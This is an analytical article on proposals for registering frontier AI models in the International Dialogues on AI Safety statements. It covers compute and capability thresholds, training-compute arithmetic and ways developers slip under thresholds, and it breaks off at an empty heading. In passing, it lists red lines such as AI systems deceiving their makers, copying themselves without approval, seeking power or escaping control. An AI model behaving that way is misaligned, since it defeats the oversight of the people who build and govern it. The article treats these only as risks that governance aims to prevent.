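# Registration of frontier AI models in the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety

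## The dialogues and the terms they use

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings at which scientists from China and Western countries discuss the most serious risks of artificial intelligence and sign a joint statement about them. Five meetings took place between October 2023 and April 2026. Signatories of the 2023 and 2024 statements asked governments, among other things, to register the most capable AI models. The request takes up only a few sentences, but Chinese and Western scientists made it together while their governments were competing over AI.

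Four computer scientists convened the first dialogue, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the press release that the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, issued with the first statement. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing. Stuart Russell founded CHAI. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.

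The Safe AI Forum, a US non-profit co-founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, organises the meetings. The Forum began in 2023 as a project of FAR.AI, an American AI safety research group, and had become independent by May 2025, when FAR.AI published *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). The two remain close, and FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on the Forum's board.

Philanthropy funds the dialogues. The investor Jaan Tallinn gave $500,000 for IDAIS in 2024, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee*. The Packard Foundation lists grants of $300,000 for 2025 and $150,000 for 2026 in *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. Good Ventures, a US foundation, records two more grants to the Safe AI Forum, totaling $1,167,513. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended both as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. The Forum takes no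 money from corporate AI labs, according to IDAIS.

### The five meetings

| Statement | Date and place | Partners | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 18–20 October 2023, Ditchley Park | CHAI, FAR.AI, Ditchley Foundation | The case for global action, with first proposals for domestic rules |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024, Aman Summer Palace | Beijing Academy of AI | Red lines for AI development |
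| Venice | 5–8 September 2024, Casa dei Tre Oci | Berggruen Institute | AI safety as a global public good; preparing for emergencies |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | AI systems that deceive their makers or escape their control |
| London | 17–19 April 2026, Royal Society | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyberattacks and biological misuse with the help of AI |

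IDAIS lists its first meeting under 31 October 2023, the day the statement came out, but *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, dates the meeting itself to 18–20 October. The scientists met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. They timed their statement for the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at the similarly named Bletchley Park at the start of November.

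The subjects have narrowed. In Oxford the scientists wrote about frontier AI in general. By London they were writing about hospitals, power grids and DNA synthesis, and they expected people with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, as Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) records.

### How a statement comes about

The procedure has been much the same each time. In Beijing, the participants spent the first day on technical and policy discussions and agreed on a text. They presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second day, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). In Venice, they worked on the statement during the first half of the event, and policy experts and former heads of state joined for the rest, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for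 Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The outside officials at these meetings were therefore shown a finished text and did not negotiate it. The statements are probably brief partly because the participants had only a day or two to agree on subjects ranging from weapons to research budgets, which is too little time to draft a registration law.

The organisers publish the statement in English and Chinese, the names of those who signed, and a short account of the programme, but not who proposed a clause or who had doubts about it. The signatures still carry some weight, because people who sign an IDAIS statement put their names to the whole text. By contrast, in December 2024 Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, co-hosted a workshop in Singapore under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but forbids them to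 attribute it to anyone. The hosts then wrote a summary and warned readers not to assume that every participant endorsed it.

Diplomats call talks between governments "track one" and unofficial talks between scholars, retired officials and other private people "track two". IDAIS is track two. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Nathan Gardels compares it to the Pugwash conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. He credits those conferences with a part in the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Gardels co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, so he is not a neutral judge of the comparison, but it does explain the method. The Pugwash scientists could not limit weapons themselves, so they worked out ideas with colleagues from the other side and took them home, and governments negotiated the treaties.

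An IDAIS signature binds no state, because a state takes on international obligations through people it has authorised to act for it, and the scientists in Beijing and Venice signed as individuals. Track one dialogues are held between governments and can produce official undertakings, even if modest ones. In September 2026, for example, the White House announced that the American and Chinese governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence" and to open a channel for reporting incidents, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026). Official statements can also lack concrete commitments. The declaration on trustworthy AI that 86 countries signed in New Delhi in February 2026 contained none, as Daily Sabah (2026) reported.

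The two tracks overlap in places. Some of the Chinese research institutes whose scientists signed in Venice receive state funding and advise the government, according to a New York Times article reprinted in Portside's *Sunday Science*. A signatory at such an institute can pass an idea to a ministry quite quickly, as advice.

### Who signs

By the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, 19 people signed in Oxford, 24 in Beijing, 31 in Venice and 32 in Shanghai. (Another of the organisers' lists adds Ya-Qin Zhang and the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song to the Venice names.)

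University researchers are the largest group of signatories. Most are computer scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, a third Turing laureate, who first signed in Beijing. Others, such as Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, study law or policy. A few signatories once held high office. Fu Ying was a Chinese vice foreign minister, Mary Robinson was President of Ireland, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar sat on the Supreme Court of California.

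Nobody from a company that builds frontier models signed in Oxford. In Beijing, the signatories included Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed in Venice, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the developer Stepfun, signed in Shanghai. Fewer signatories came from American companies. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed in Venice and Shanghai, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, signed in Shanghai. No head of an American frontier lab signed any of the four statements.

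Some signatories work for public bodies. Ong Chen Hui is an assistant chief executive of Singapore's media and technology regulator, and Kwok-Yan Lam runs the country's AI Safety Institute. Karine Perset works at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, signed in Shanghai. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, British government officials signed in Beijing, but the organisers' list contains none.

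The organisers also sign the statements. Six of the 31 people who signed the Venice statement work for the Safe AI Forum or head FAR.AI or the Berggruen Institute.

### What their agreement is worth as evidence

The IDAIS organisers bring together people who can help reduce extreme risks. These lists record who signed, but not how many people declined or never came. They therefore cannot show how opinion divides among AI researchers, as a survey of a defined population could. The lists also overlap, so they are not independent samples. In total, 47 different people signed the three statements that call for registration, and about half of the Venice signatories had already signed in Oxford or Beijing. Several signatories are active in the same cause elsewhere. Gleave, Tang and Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, also appear in *Individual Signatories*, the list for a separate appeal called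 the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

Yao and Zhang are eminent, but their signatures do not show what Chinese scientists in general believe, let alone what Chinese officials believe. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that warnings of an AI catastrophe feel remote and Western to many people in China.

Joint statements are compromises, so signatories may not hold every view in the text. In Oxford and Beijing the signatories asked for a third of AI research and development spending to go to safety. Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, signed both times, but speaking for himself in March 2024 he suggested at least 10 or 15 per cent. AI Safety in China noted that Ya-Qin Zhang's own proposal also fell short of a third. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, kept its 2023 warning to 22 words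 so that experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies could all sign, as reported in The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. The IDAIS statements are far longer and more specific, so a signature gives more information about support for the whole package but is weaker evidence of support for any one sentence in it, including the one or two on registration.

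The statements show that prominent scientists from both sides, and a few people with commercial interests at stake, could agree on wording about registration. According to AI Safety in China, two of the signatories, Zhang Peng and Li Hang, had not previously voiced major concerns about frontier risks, and the Beijing statement does not commit their companies to any concrete safety measures. The signatures are evidence against the claim that registration is a purely Western idea, but they do not show that most experts want it.

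### The technical and legal terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. An unchanged model can be a frontier model one year and fall well behind the next as more capable models are released.

Developers produce a model through a training run, a long computation that adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to fit a large body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that run. Engineers count it in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. For language models a common rule of thumb is

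C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes in training. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Lawmakers who want a duty to apply only to powerful models need to set a threshold above which it applies. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, and a developer can work out in advance whether a planned run will exceed it. A capability threshold is a level of ability, for example at finding security flaws in software. To know whether a model has reached it, somebody has to test the model or predict its abilities.

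Red lines are things that no AI system should do or be able to do. The Beijing signatories named five: copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks, and deceiving its makers. A developer whose model passes a threshold has done nothing wrong but has more obligations, whereas a model that crosses a red line should not be in operation at all. In Venice the scientists connected the two ideas through "early-warning thresholds", capability levels at which a model may be near a red line.

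Registration is a duty to enter a model or a training run in a government's records, while licensing is a duty to get the government's permission first. Car owners, for example, have to give the authorities their own and the vehicle's details, and can be fined for failing to do so, but they don't have to show that they drive well to register the car. To get a driving licence, they have to pass a test, and the examiner can refuse them.

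People often treat registration and licensing as the same thing. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported rules under which makers of large models would "register for a government-issued license", in The New York Times' words, which is licensing even though the phrase uses "register". The IDAIS signatories also made requests that come close to licensing, but they made them separately from registration, so a government could adopt the register without them. In Oxford they wanted developers of the most advanced models to satisfy regulators, during training and before release, that their systems would not cross red lines. In Venice they suggested that states could make further training or deployment of some models depend on independent experts' approval of a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe.

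## What each statement says about registration

The Oxford signatories asked for registration in 38 words and the Beijing signatories in 42. The Venice statement mentions registration only in the phrase "model registration", which appears twice. The London statement has no registration clause, and published summaries of the Shanghai statement mention none. The Oxford and Beijing requests also differ in substance, so a law based on the Oxford text would create a different register from one based on the Beijing text.

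| Statement | What goes in the register | Threshold | Compulsory? | Stated purpose | Role of other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | The creation, sale or use of models, including open-source copies and derivatives | Capability | Yes, "mandatory" | Visibility into emerging risks | None in the clause, which concerns domestic regulation |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Models and training runs | Compute or capability | Implied but not stated | Visibility into the most advanced AI, and levers to stop dangerous models | None in the clause, which concerns domestic registration |
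| Venice, September 2024 | Models | None given | States would commit to it; no explicit duty on developers | Preparing for emergencies | States agree on it together, and an international body sees that they adopt it |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Summaries mention no registration | – | – | – | – |
| London, April 2026 | No registration clause | None for registration; cyber capability thresholds trigger testing | – | – | – |

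### A compulsory register of models

In their 2023 Oxford statement, the scientists recommended "mandatory registration for the creation, sale or use of models" above a capability threshold, according to the text that CHAI released. The Beijing and Venice signatories did not use the word "mandatory" for registration, so the claim that IDAIS called for mandatory registration refers to the Oxford statement.

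The creator, seller and user of a model are often different organisations. For example, one company trains a model, a second sells access to it through its cloud service, and a hospital uses it to summarise patients' notes. Read literally, the clause requires all three to register. But the signatories may have meant only that a company can't avoid registration by keeping a model for its own use or by selling one it didn't build, and the text supports either reading.

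The Oxford clause also extends to open-source copies and derivatives, which the other clauses do not mention. A copy is the same model on someone else's machine, and a derivative is a changed version of it, for example one trained further on new data. The people who hold them may have had no contact with the original developer.

The signatories wanted the register only to inform governments, giving them "critical and currently missing visibility into emerging risks". In separate sentences, they asked governments to monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require independent audits, and asked developers to hand over risk assessments and predictions of how their systems will behave. A register based on the Oxford statement therefore need not hold any risk assessments. They wanted audits for developers of "frontier models", but the registration clause does not use that phrase, and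 a capability threshold might cover more models than those at the frontier, or fewer.

Shutting down dangerous systems also comes under a separate heading. The signatories wanted any system that crosses a red line to be terminated, along with all its copies. That requires knowing where the copies are, and a register that included open-source copies would help, though the signatories did not draw this connection.

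Before the scientists met, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) argued for a national registry in a July 2023 commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Gillian Hadfield signed the Oxford statement three months later, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar signed the Venice statement. More than 20 scientists and governance experts attended the Oxford meeting, according to Tsinghua AIR (2023), but only some of them signed the statement.

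### Training runs and "levers"

Five months later the Beijing signatories wrote in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that "we should immediately implement domestic registration" for models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. This request must be meant for governments, since scientists can't implement a register.

The largest change in the Beijing statement is the addition of training runs. The Oxford wording applies only when a model above the capability threshold exists or is being created. A training run can go on for months before there is a finished model to test, and a government could learn of the run during that time from a register. But the Beijing text does not specify when developers must register, so a rule that let them register a run after it had ended would satisfy the wording while losing most of this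 advantage.

Compute also appears as a threshold for the first time, and no later IDAIS text on registration uses it. The phrase "compute or capability thresholds" could mean that each government may choose which kind of threshold to use, or that a model must be registered if it passes either one. The difference matters for a model that needed little compute but turned out to be very good at, say, finding security flaws. Only the first reading would let a government leave such a model unregistered by choosing a compute threshold.

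The stated purpose also expanded. Registration should give governments visibility into the most advanced AI within their borders and "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". A register alone cannot stop a model from being distributed or operated, so a government would need a further legal power, such as the power to order a registered developer to withdraw a model. The signatories did not specify which power they meant. This part of the clause brings registration closer to licensing than anything in the Oxford clause does, though it still does not require permission.

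The Beijing clause omits the Oxford statement's references to sale or use and to open-source copies. It also drops the word "mandatory", but it is still hard to read it as a request for a voluntary scheme. It appears under the heading "Roadmap to Red Line Enforcement", and the signatories wanted registration to "ensure" that governments have visibility. A voluntary register can't ensure that, because the developers a government most needs to know about could stay out of it.

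The role of registration also changed, from one item in a list of domestic rules in the Oxford statement to a means of enforcing the red lines in the Beijing statement. The Oxford statement introduced the red lines in the paragraph after registration. The Beijing statement followed registration with globally aligned requirements, backed by international audits and conditions on market access.

### A commitment between states

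IDAIS's Venice statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), says the international community "should consider" setting up three processes. One consists of emergency preparedness agreements, under which national AI safety authorities would "commit to implement model registration and disclosures, incident reporting, tripwires, and contingency plans". Tripwires are warning signs, fixed in advance, that set off a response. The statement also proposes a new international body to ensure that states adopt "a minimal set of effective safety preparedness measures", including model registration.

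In Oxford and Beijing the scientists advised each government on its own laws, so a single country could have followed the advice alone. In Venice they described an agreement between states. The wording is much weaker than in Beijing, with "should consider setting up" an agreement in place of "should immediately implement" a register. But the word "minimal" suggests that the signatories thought even an unambitious state ought to accept registration.

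The Venice statement sets no threshold for registration, so read literally it would cover every model, even one that a student trains on a laptop. The signatories can hardly have meant this, because the whole statement concerns advanced systems that could cause a catastrophe. The thresholds it does contain, including the early-warning ones, apply to other duties, such as the duty to make a safety case. A government could reasonably use one of these thresholds for its register, but it would be adding to the statement rather than applying it.

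The Venice phrase "model registration" does not mention training runs, but a passage about research near the end of the statement does. In it, the signatories hoped that verification methods might one day let states check each other's safety-related claims, including "declarations of significant training runs". They assumed that states would make such declarations but did not ask for them, and they did not define "significant". These declarations would also differ from entries in the Beijing register, because a state would make them to other states, whereas a developer registers a run with its own government.

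### The Chinese versions

The statements have official Chinese translations. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是"全球公共产品",全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) prints the Venice statement in both languages and labels the English as the original and the Chinese as a translation. Where the two differ, the English is presumably closer to what the scientists discussed, but officials in Beijing are more likely to have read the Chinese.

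The Chinese version of the Oxford statement calls for 强制注册, "compulsory registration", which is as strong as the English wording. It differs slightly in applying to "AI systems" (人工智能系统) above certain capability thresholds, where the English has "models" and a single threshold. A system can include more than a model. A chatbot, for instance, combines a model with filters, a search tool and an interface, so a law that registered systems might require a new entry whenever a company built a new product on an old model. The translators probably did not intend this, because the same sentence also mentions the use of models.

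A more important difference concerns the red lines. In English, developers "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that their most advanced systems will not cross them, whereas in Chinese they must prove it "in order to obtain the regulators' approval" (以获得监管机构的批准). The Chinese version explicitly states a licensing requirement that the English only implies. This requirement comes in the paragraph after the one on registration, so a Chinese reader could easily take the two as parts of a single approval system, although neither version makes registration itself subject to approval.

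The translators of the Venice statement again chose 注册 for registration. The phrase first appears as 模型注册和披露制度, "systems of model registration and disclosure". The added word 制度 suggests a standing institution with rules, while the English could also mean a simple procedure. The translators used 申报 for the declarations of training runs, the same word used for declaring goods to customs or income to the tax office. Such declarations report facts to an authority that may check them, so the word suits a passage about verification.

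Neither statement uses 备案, "filing", the Chinese government's name for its own procedure for AI services, so the scientists did not explicitly ask China to extend that procedure. The choice of 注册 may even suggest a stricter process. Under China's rules for medical devices, makers of the lowest-risk products only have to file them (备案), while riskier products need registration (注册), which includes an examination by the regulator before they can be sold. A Chinese lawyer who knew these rules could read 注册 as including an examination, although the word also covers signing up for a website. The English "registration" has a similar range, and neither Chinese statement shows which sense the translators intended.

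The Beijing clause would be the most useful to compare because it is the only one that applies registration to training runs. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the Beijing statement only in English, so its copy does not show whether the Chinese term for registering a run is 注册, 申报 or something else.

### What the later statements ask for

According to IDAIS, the Shanghai statement of July 2025 makes three requests. Developers of advanced models should have to evaluate their models' safety and monitor them before and after deployment. Countries should agree on verifiable red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards. Researchers should develop systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter issue from an organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, describes the same requests and adds that much of the content echoes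 earlier IDAIS statements. NetEase's *WAIC 2025* (2025), a weaker source self-published on a Chinese web portal, also mentions third-party assessments, a way to switch models off at any time and mandatory disclosure of risks.

None of these summaries mentions registration, but that is weak evidence that the full statement omits it. IDAIS's short accounts of the Oxford, Beijing and Venice meetings do not mention registration either, although all three statements include it. The summaries do show that registration was not among the main requests in Shanghai, and the accounts of the earlier meetings suggest the same was true there.

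The full London statement, which Tsinghua AIR published in both languages, has no registration clause for models or training runs. The signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds for cyberattacks. A model that reached a threshold would have to be tested before deployment, and its wider release would be delayed if the results warranted it. A delay would give defenders time to assess the risk and repair the flaws that the model could exploit. The signatories thought this particularly important for open-weight models, because nobody can recall one after its release. They wanted these rules in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

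It is unclear who would be party to the compact. The Chinese term is 法律契约, which uses 契约, a general word for a contract or covenant, rather than 条约, the usual word for a treaty. Governments and developers would set the thresholds jointly, so the signatories could have meant a contract between a state and its companies, an agreement among states, or a law negotiated with industry.

For biology, they suggested tiers of oversight, like the biosafety levels that set the precautions a laboratory must take with a given germ. Government authorities would get early access to systems that might give dangerous help with biological weapons, so that developers would not be the only ones judging the risk.

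The rules requested in the London statement could keep a finished model off the market, whereas a register does not hold up any release. But the London rules apply only to models with particular dangerous abilities, and cyber models would be tested just before deployment. The Beijing clause would have told a government about a large training run regardless of what the resulting model could do. The London scheme probably includes some notice to the authorities, since officials cannot test an unreleased model without knowing that it exists, but that notice would cover fewer models than a general register and could come much later. This is slightly at odds with the closing lines of the London statement, which say that preparing before capabilities emerge "must now be the default posture".

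The London signatories also wanted developers of the most capable cyber models to verify their users' identities, and wanted only validated users, such as researchers at vetted institutions, to have access to the most dangerous biological capabilities. Companies would then hold information about users, whereas the earlier proposals had governments holding information about models.

### Why the clause may have disappeared

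The organisers have not explained the omission, so any explanation is an inference from the texts and their dates. It can apply with confidence only to London, where the clause is certainly missing.

The political climate might explain why the scientists stopped asking for registration, but two things count against this. Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, the day after the IDAIS meeting there ended. Days earlier, President Trump had announced a strategy to "remove red tape and onerous regulation", as reported in Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025). Scientists who expected Washington to reject any new duty on developers might have stopped asking for one. But Li called for a global governance framework "as soon as possible", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection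 of official statements compiled by an American non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence. The London text also replaced the register with legally required delays. Holding back a finished product burdens a company far more than filling in a form, so scientists softening their requests to suit the White House would be unlikely to make that change. The text also used the word "mandatory" again, this time for the screening of DNA orders.

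The dates do not fit well with the idea that the scientists dropped their request for registration because new laws had made it unnecessary. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, notes that regulators in the United States and the European Union were already using training compute to identify models that might cause large-scale harm. On 30 October 2023, the day before the Oxford statement came out, President Biden signed an order that made developers report large training runs. The EU's AI Act entered into force a month before the Venice meeting. The scientists still asked for registration in Beijing and Venice. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which gave them a reason to repeat the request, but they did not do so in London.

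Doubts about thresholds may have played some part. A register needs a rule about who must enter, and *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., August 2025) said it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. Two of its co-authors, Robert Trager and Karine Perset, had signed IDAIS statements. Such doubts could explain why the Venice signatories gave registration no threshold and why compute did not reappear in the statements after Beijing. They can't explain why the London statement left out registration, because the London signatories based their main cyber proposal on thresholds and left governments and developers to work them out.

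Hadfield, who had argued for a register before the first dialogue, signed the Beijing and Venice statements and took part in the Shanghai meeting, so the people who favoured a register do not seem to have left the dialogues.

The explanation that best fits the texts is that the meetings had different subjects. In Beijing the scientists discussed possible regulatory regimes, and in Venice they worked on ways to enforce the red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. A register is a natural proposal for such meetings. The Chinese reporter 古雨 (2025), in *"AI教父"辛顿, 姚期智等科学家*, wrote that the Beijing statement dealt with defining, governing and evaluating risks, while the statement from the fourth dialogue, in Shanghai, dealt with keeping general-purpose AI aligned and under control. If registration is missing from the Shanghai statement,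 the meeting's subject can't be the whole explanation, because the scientists again called for red lines and for an international body to help verify them.

This explanation works better for London. The signatories were worried about criminals, terrorists and lone individuals using models built by others. A register of developers and training runs would reveal little about such people, while identity checks, early access for defenders and delayed releases target them directly. The London signatories also described their cyber measures as "illustrative steps" that would not be sufficient, so leaving registration off the list did not withdraw the earlier request.

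## Which models would have to be registered

The signatories never said how powerful a model must be to require registration. The Oxford and Beijing statements refer to thresholds without specifying an amount of compute or a list of capabilities, and the Venice statement's request has no threshold at all. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a legal overview from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that a compute threshold could clarify policies that refer broadly to "advanced systems", as the Venice statement does. Lawmakers would have to define the threshold, and a register could have a handful of entries or tens of thousands depending on their choice.

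The Beijing signatories applied both compute and capability thresholds to training runs. A compute threshold can trigger registration before training starts, because a developer can work out a run's compute in advance. A capability threshold can't easily do so, because it would have to rest on a forecast. According to *Training Compute Thresholds*, developers can test early versions of a model during training, but forecasts made beforehand are probably still unreliable.

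The two kinds of threshold also cover different models. A compute threshold covers any model trained with enough compute, even if it performs poorly, while a capability threshold covers any model that does well enough on a chosen test, however little compute it used. Specialised biological models, for example, generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose ones. A compute threshold set for chatbots would miss them, but a test of biological design skills might not.

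### Three invented models

The 6 in the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D (N parameters, D training tokens) is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. Running a token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly four more.

The table applies the formula to three hypothetical models and compares the results with the thresholds in the EU's AI Act (10²⁵ FLOP) and President Biden's 2023 executive order (10²⁶ FLOP).

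| Invented model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Very large | 2 trillion | 30 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Distilled | 30 billion | 10 trillion, written by a larger model | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

For the large model, the calculation is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is a similar real model, which Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps databases of AI models, estimates at 3.8 × 10²⁵. At the 2024 prices in *Training Compute Thresholds*, the computing alone would cost about $25 million for the large model, $250 million for the very large one and $1.3 million for the distilled one.

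Distillation means training a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". The student may stay below the line only if the government doesn't count the computation used to generate that output. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. If the very large model generated the 10 trillion tokens, that took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and counting it raises the student's total to 4.2 × 10²⁵. If the large model generated them, the total is 9.8 × 10²⁴, just under the lower line. A recital in the EU's AI Act counts the generation of such data, whereas *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends counting only pre-training, the main run on a large body of data.

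The formula's result also depends on which parameters are counted in a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parameters on each token. V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion on each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is close to the number of operations the computers performed. Counting all the parameters gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A register's rules would have to specify which method to use. Hooker (2024) pointed out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the policies of the time did not clearly do this.

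### The argument over compute in 2024

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Developers can calculate compute cheaply, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing a model's design or data. A developer that cuts compute to evade the threshold will usually end up with a worse model. Small companies and universities can't afford training runs above a high threshold, so the duty to register falls on firms that can bear it.

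They called training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and wanted to use it only as an initial filter. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, a model with fewer errors tends to be more capable, and a more capable model tends to be riskier, but none of these links is perfect. Developers above the compute threshold would notify the authorities and test their models, and the test results would help decide which safety measures to require. They thought such a crude measure should trigger only light duties. Registration is about the least burdensome duty a government can impose, so by this argument it suits a compute threshold well.

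Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, thought the thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Neither the American nor the European government had justified its number. Small models were also catching up with large ones. On one public leaderboard, the best daily scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 per cent to 77 per cent in two years. Hooker's examples include Llama-3 8B, which easily outperformed Falcon 180B. Fewer parameters don't always mean less compute, because a small model can train on more data. But by the formula, training Falcon on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training Llama-3 8B took about a fifth of that.

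Hooker also found ways round the rules. For example, Biden's order set a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but a developer could avoid it by keeping such data below half of the total. Hooker preferred a threshold that adjusts automatically, covering perhaps the top 5 to 10 per cent of models each year on an index of several measures. That would keep the workload steady, but officials can rank a year's models only once they exist, so they couldn't use this threshold to get advance notice of a training run.

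Much of this disagreement depends on what developers must do when a model exceeds the threshold. If they have to pay for long tests, a badly chosen threshold wastes a lot of money on harmless models, whereas registering a harmless model only wastes a form. The more serious error for a register is to miss a dangerous model below the threshold, because the government may never hear of it. Heim and Koessler expected this problem to grow gradually. They accepted that improvements made after pre-training could match the effect of using 5 to 20 times as much training compute, but thought them unlikely to let a model skip several generations.

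### How the link has weakened since

Since late 2024, developers have found large gains in the later stages of training and in the use of finished models. An early example was o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Ord (2025) describes in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* how o1's scores on a difficult mathematics test rose with both more reinforcement learning and more computation per question.

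DeepSeek soon achieved something similar with much less pre-training. In January 2025 it released R1, a further-trained version of V3, and reported results close to o1's in mathematics and programming. V3's training compute was a third of the lower line, while Epoch AI believes that o1's exceeded it. A month later OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI puts at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Many people found it disappointing, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. The change therefore came faster than Heim and Koessler had expected, at least in mathematics and programming.

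A government can deal with part of this by counting all the compute spent before release. Heim and Koessler favoured counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, usually added about 1 per cent to the compute used. This reason gets weaker as developers spend more compute on reinforcement learning. If a developer spends 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pre-training and 4 × 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning, the model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP only when both are counted.

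Computation at the time of use is harder to include, because it happens after release and the users decide how much to pay for. Ord gives a rule of thumb for its effect:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of computation at use

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so using ten times the computation per task improves performance about as much as using five times the pre-training. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP performs like one trained with about 10²⁷ when it gets 10,000 times the usual computation per task. By the same rule, the hypothetical distilled model would need about 12 times the usual computation to match a model at the lower line, and about 310 times to match one at the higher line.

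The rule is rough because many techniques stop helping after a certain point, although developers were quickly raising that point when Ord wrote. Extra computation helps most where somebody can check the answer objectively, as in mathematics and programming. An attacker can check whether hacking code works, so the rule may hold fairly well for the cyberattacks in the Beijing red lines, but it probably holds less well for persuasion or deception.

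A threshold on use would have its own problems. It would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself, as Ord notes, so the same model could need registering in one company and not in another. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) adds that several parties can share the computation, and that one AI agent can store partial results for another to use later. Some agents also keep learning while they work, which makes it harder to separate training from use. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing threshold rule imposes a duty based on computation at use.

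Distillation weakens the link between training compute and capability even if users spend nothing extra. The student model benefits from the teacher's training, but many counting rules leave the teacher's compute out of the student's total. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, describes a student that is nearly as capable as its teacher and still below 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers can also get round a threshold by reusing parts of existing models or expanding a smaller one, which are among the methods *Beyond Training* takes from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos.

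Because of these developments, being below a compute threshold no longer gives much assurance that a model is harmless. There is still good reason to register models far above the threshold, since they are likely to be among the more capable ones.

### How many models are above each line

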